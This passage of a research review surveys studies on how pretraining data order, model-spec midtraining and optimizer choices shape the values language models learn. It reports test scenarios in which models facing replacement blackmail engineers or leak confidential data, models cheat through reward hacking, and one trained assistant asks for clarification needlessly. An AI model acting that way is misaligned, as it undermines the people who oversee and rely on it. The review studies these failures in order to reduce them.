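A second experiment is closer to a question about values. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on short descriptions of people, with rules such as "anyone named Alice must be a builder." The share of data that broke the rules stayed at 40% in balanced training and rose from 5% to 80% in imbalanced training, but the total amount of rule-breaking data was the same. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups of models without any rule-breaking examples.

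Afterward, both groups of models almost never broke the rules when writing freely. But on prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the models from balanced training still gave a higher probability to answers that broke it than the other group did. A test based only on ordinary output would not have shown this difference.

The order of the pretraining data mattered in this experiment, even though total exposure was equal. Models that saw mostly rule-following data first did about as well as models pretrained with only 5% rule-breaking data throughout. Models that saw the same data in reverse order did as badly as those with 80% throughout. This is surprising because the better models had seen mostly rule-breaking data just before fine-tuning. The earlier data apparently had a lasting effect on how these models represented the rules.

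Bruijns and colleagues caution that it is unclear to what extent these effects occur in larger models, which learn many overlapping tasks at once. By analogy, a developer might keep text showing bad behavior out of early pretraining. Testing this would require pretraining at least two copies of a language model on the same text in different orders, which costs far more than changing a fine-tuning setting or a later stage such as midtraining on a written specification.

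## Using these findings to control which values a model learns

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers changed a training setting and recorded what the model learned. Developers must work in reverse, starting with the values they want and choosing training that produces them.

Some companies write down the values they want a model to learn, in a document that OpenAI calls a model spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. They then fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant behaves as the document describes. But different values could explain the same conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to determine which of these values the model learns by teaching it, before fine-tuning, what its spec contains and why.

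### Two explanations for the same cheese preferences

The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers generate varied documents that discuss the spec and train the model on them as if they were ordinary web text. They then teach the model to chat and train it on demonstrations of the intended behavior.

In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues used demonstration chats in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant with these preferences might favor affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

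The copy trained on documents about affordability then preferred more affordable items in areas like art, fashion and transportation. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four seeds. Training on many documents about affordability might by itself make a model favor cheap things, so the researchers also trained models on the documents without the cheese chats, and these models showed the values less strongly.

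Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the documents and the chats achieved together beyond what each achieved alone:

$$\Delta = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Here $T$ is how often a model expresses the value. Suppose the rate is 30% with neither kind of training, 35% with the chats alone and 45% with the documents alone. If the two effects add up, the rate with both is 50% and $\Delta$ is zero. If the documents also change what the model learns from the chats, the rate with both might be 70%, which would make $\Delta$ 0.20.

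| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Each came from a single seed, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring. Documents can therefore change how a model interprets ambiguous demonstrations, but at this scale a developer couldn't rely on them to do so for any particular model and value.

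### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a safety problem. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained how a fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were simple single-turn conversations.

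| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misaligned behavior. The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5 and a modest one for Qwen3, but they were much less effective without the demonstrations.

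The documents' value also depended on how many demonstrations the model received. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed only about a tenth as many demonstrations with written reasoning to reach a similar misalignment rate. When demonstrations were plentiful, the model trained without the documents caught up. But both versions had misalignment rates near zero at that point, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a remaining difference. This comparison used one seed.

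The agentic experiment also reversed the usual order of training, in which a model trains on the documents before it learns to chat. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the researchers explain that they used models that could already chat because they wanted to know whether the method would help production models.

Baines and colleagues closely reproduced the agentic result, then replaced some of the demonstrations with answers that violated the spec. With 2% replaced, the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5 trained on the documents rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without them. With 20% replaced, the rate with the documents was 67%, about the same as before any alignment training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the demonstrations violated the spec.

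### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Model spec midtraining relies on the idea that a model generalizes better if it learns why a behavior is right. Kutasov and colleagues tested this while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing engineers. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the tests, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

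They then had the model respond to such scenarios with a temporary instruction in the system prompt, for example to think carefully about its role and work openly within established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. Training on the best version lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

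The strong generalization from the ethical-advice chats also depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the chats, Claude was shown the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Leaving out this step raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%. The rewritten answers were probably better in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

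Li and colleagues came closer to isolating it by varying the spec. They started with five rules, then either added explanations of the values behind them or split them into more detailed rules of the same total length. Both changes reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%.

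Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models recalled the constitution better when trained on documents than when trained on the same information in chat form. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models have already learned to absorb facts from documents during pretraining, while chat data mainly teaches them how to respond.

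The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training rewarded harmlessness. Varying the training situations also helped. The researchers took chats that contained harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. The model then improved faster on the agentic tests. The tool descriptions may have kept it from treating "refuse harmful requests" as a rule for plain chats only.

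Even so, the models didn't fully adopt the character in the documents. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

### The same approach on Gemini 3 Flash

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether these methods also work on another company's model. They wrote a list of positive traits, then generated documents describing a Gemini model with those traits and chats in which the assistant showed them. They trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash on the documents, the chats or both.

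Four tests differed from the training chats, which were single-turn requests for difficult advice. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, playing a client, pressed it to confirm a series of delusions. In another, an automated auditor had five turns to make the model violate a given trait and could change its approach after each reply. Training on the chats improved results on all four. Training on the documents helped on most of them, often adding to the improvement from the chats. The models' general abilities hardly changed.

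Midtraining was much harder to get right. The researchers went many weeks without a positive result, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Their first midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Starting from a model that had not yet learned to chat seemed to help, as did documents that explained how to weigh the traits against one another. The researchers didn't test these choices separately.

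The chats also taught unintended habits. To encourage good judgment about when to act, the team wrote examples in which the assistant asked the user to clarify a vague request. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few clear requests to distinguish "ask when the request is vague" from "always ask".

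To catch such patterns before training, the researchers had a language model scan batches of examples for recurring features and count how often each appeared. They then removed the examples that opened by validating the user's emotions, because they suspected that this habit led the model to accept delusions. After retraining, the model opened 20% of its answers that way, down from 26%, but accepted delusions about as often as before. A model can therefore learn a habit from its data that seems to explain a failure but doesn't cause it.

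### A negative result at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result two months before Anthropic's studies appeared. The researchers used a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs chose well in difficult situations. They trained a second copy on a similar number of documents in which the AIs chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on math, coding and question-answering tasks. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or distorted the effect of the documents.

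On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy that had read about good AIs scored best and the copy that had read about bad AIs scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions taken from a safety textbook. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies that had read documents scored about the same, with two exceptions. The copy that had read about good AIs did better on a blackmail test, and the copy that had read about bad AIs did better on a broad test of concern for people's well-being.

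Both of these copies also did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the fictional AIs chose to do. On agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that can lead a model to cheat, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

### Why the results differ

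All four projects trained models on generated documents, but their procedures differed in other ways.

| Project | Content of the documents | Later training | Effect on distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spec midtraining | A spec and the reasons for it | Demonstrations that follow the spec | Large improvement |
| Anthropic's constitution documents | A constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Chat data, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Improvement that lasted |
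| Gemini traits | A Gemini model with the desired traits | Demonstrations of the traits | Improvement on most tests |
| OpenAI's scenarios | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly | Reinforcement learning on math, coding and similar tasks | No consistent effect |

OpenAI's experiment most resembles Li and colleagues' control without demonstrations, which also did much worse than the full method, so the two results are compatible. Documents may mainly influence what a model learns from later examples of good behavior, and OpenAI's later training contained no such examples. The difference could also come from the documents, since a model may learn less from stories about an AI's choice than from a discussion of principles. Nobody has run OpenAI's training pipeline on Anthropic's documents, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

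Baines and colleagues varied some of these factors one at a time in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. A "Charter" sets out rules for choosing a crew fairly, while a rival set of documents describes clerks who maximize profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one approach or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches picked the same crew.

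When the two approaches later disagreed, the model that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. A control model that had read unrelated text followed the Charter 37% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a setting where the model had fewer associations from pretraining.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases that favored the other approach. The Charter model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and increasing its documents to a billion tokens raised this to just 17%. The profit model kept more of its preference, choosing the cheapest crew in 46% of cases and following the Charter in 38%, whereas the control model given the same 164 examples followed the Charter in 77%. The documents still had some influence, but a small number of examples that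 separated the two approaches outweighed much of it.

The kind of document mattered too. Gemma 3 12B followed the Charter in 65% of the conflicts after reading documents that included worked cases, 37% after reading only general descriptions and 22% after reading unrelated text. Documents also helped less with rules that never affected the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with the Charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The method of later training can also weaken the documents' effect. When the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on another Gemma model, without written reasoning, the Charter documents changed its choices by only 8%.

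A model's existing beliefs may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. Afterward, the model defended this view even in debate. When the researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding tests, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. An inoculation prompt prevented the problem.

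Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and these did lead models that learned to cheat to express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more predictably than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice. This fits the cheese experiment, since pretraining probably gives a model no firm idea of what liking cream cheese implies. It fits the blackmail results less well, because Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail partly to what models had absorbed from science fiction. But the documents in that case described a whole character instead of contradicting one belief.

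### How much control do numerical settings offer?

Changing a learning rate or an optimizer takes almost no work compared with writing a spec and generating millions of tokens about it. Researchers disagree about how much such a change can achieve.

One view is that numerical settings matter mainly when several rules fit the data about equally well. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes a clear case in financial forecasting, where the data is mostly noise. Networks trained with different optimizers can reach statistically indistinguishable test losses and still compute different functions, so the choice of optimizer determines which function a network learns. The optimizer has less influence when one rule fits the data much better than the others. The ship experiments support this view, because the content of the fine-tuning examples affected the models' choices more than large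 changes in the number of documents did.

Training settings matter most when the data is ambiguous, but this isn't a reason to ignore them, because data for a large network is almost always somewhat ambiguous. The network can learn a wrong rule and memorize the exceptions. In the colored-digit experiments, some training images showed that color was the wrong rule, yet the learning rate still had a large effect on how well big networks did without the color cue.

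Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have neglected the optimizer as a means of control. In their view, the field judges optimizers almost entirely by speed, a habit carried over from simpler problems with a single best solution. A neural network has many good solutions, and the optimizer affects which one it reaches. They add that a developer who starts from a large pretrained model can't easily change its architecture but can still choose how to fine-tune it.

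Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes into account how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others, kept more of their performance on the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW. Their internal representations also used fewer dimensions, which may have left more capacity for the later tasks. In a related experiment, lowering Adam's learning rate didn't remove its disadvantage. If this held for language models, the choice of optimizer could help protect an early preference from later training. Pascanu and colleagues present these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a method, and none of them involves values.

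To know whether a new learning rate has strengthened honesty or flattery, a developer needs to test the model on cases where the two lead to different answers. Without such a test the developer would be guessing, because the ranking of optimizers reversed when researchers changed the brightness of a single pixel. But a developer who has these cases could train on them directly, which usually has a larger and more predictable effect than changing the settings.

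However, training on test cases can make the test unreliable. When Anthropic trained on scenarios that resembled its blackmail tests, the test scores improved much more than the model's behavior elsewhere. Choosing settings by their test scores uses much less information from the test than training on it does. A developer could therefore reserve some separating cases for choosing settings and keep others unseen for a final check. The final check is needed because the best of many settings will look good partly by luck, as happened with the 29 learning-rate schedules.

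Changing a setting is easy, but finding the right value takes training runs. Testing four settings with five seeds each would require 20 runs, which is feasible for a small adapter but not for pretraining a leading model. Some settings also have drawbacks for the finished model. A KL penalty, for example, can keep a preference narrow but may prevent the model from learning what the developer wants to teach.

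Developers therefore experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over. The ship experiments partly support this hope. The main pattern, in which documents steer the model until a few conflicting examples outweigh them, appeared in models with 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters. But the documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any amount tested, so a developer who had experimented only at that size would have abandoned the method. Numerical settings seem to carry over even less reliably. In the DPO experiments, the best settings for the larger models on one dataset were the worst of those tested on another.

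It is also unclear how closely published experiments resemble the training of commercial models. Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than the public ones they used. Anthropic applied its methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues report no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. A small experiment can reasonably suggest the direction of an effect, but developers have to use the larger model to measure the effect's size and the point at which it disappears.

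Some values may also be easier to control than others. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of rough research notes, considers a model that learns only part of its spec. The model might keep values that appear often in early training or that trainers can easily check. It would be more likely to lose values that often reduce its reward, such as honesty on subjects where its graders hold mistaken beliefs. But the notes add that a developer who had failed at part of alignment would probably have misunderstood how models acquire values, and should be less confident of controlling the model's other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training on some values leads to behavior that reflects others, so that developers could account for this when choosing which values to train.

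### What a developer would have to measure

To tell whether a setting changes a model's values, a developer needs several runs with each setting, because two runs that differ only in random seed can differ about as much as two runs with different settings. Jose and Stastny did four runs with their documents and five without, and all four scored higher on misalignment than any of the five. If the documents had no effect, this would happen by chance only 1 time in 126, or 0.8% of the time. With two runs of each kind, the same pattern would happen by chance 1 time in 6, which is too often to rule out luck.

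The repeated runs should also include the stage under study. Most of Baines and colleagues' results come from one run per condition. In one experiment, they repeated the fine-tuning several times from the same midtrained model. This takes much less compute than repeating the midtraining, but it can't show how much results vary between midtraining runs.

As with learning rates, a developer should compare checkpoints with equal training loss. Those models may still have different values, since networks with equal loss can compute different functions. For midtraining, the amount of text should match too. Baines and colleagues trained their control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. OpenAI's third copy received no extra training, so the other two may have beaten it on a chat test because of the subject of their documents or because they were trained on more text.

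Most importantly, the test has to distinguish between the values the model might have learned. In an early version of the ship game, the Charter didn't always determine the right crew. When it didn't, the models defaulted to the cheapest candidate, which made it impossible to tell the two motives apart. The researchers fixed the rules, then adjusted the prices until a control model chose each approach about equally often. Without that adjustment, an existing tendency to save money could have looked like an effect of the documents.

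They could then measure how strong a preference was by increasing how much the model had to give up to follow the Charter. The Charter model trained only on ambiguous examples kept following the rules as this sacrifice grew. The version trained with 2% conflicting examples followed them much less often when the sacrifice was larger. A test with a single small sacrifice could have made the two models look more alike than they were.

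Success at a task can also mislead. Baines and colleagues taught models an invented programming language, "Python 4", and fine-tuned them on examples that used only four of its eight unusual rules. The models got better at solving problems designed for the other four rules, but almost always through workarounds. In direct tests, GLM-4.5-Air's use of those four rules fell from 74.6% to 49.6% during fine-tuning. A developer who counted only solved problems would have concluded that the model was learning the whole language.

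Asking a model about its values can't replace testing how it behaves. The Charter model trained on ambiguous examples and the one that had seen 2% conflicting examples knew the rules equally well and, in conversation, expressed about the same preference for following them over making a profit. But when assigning crews, one followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.
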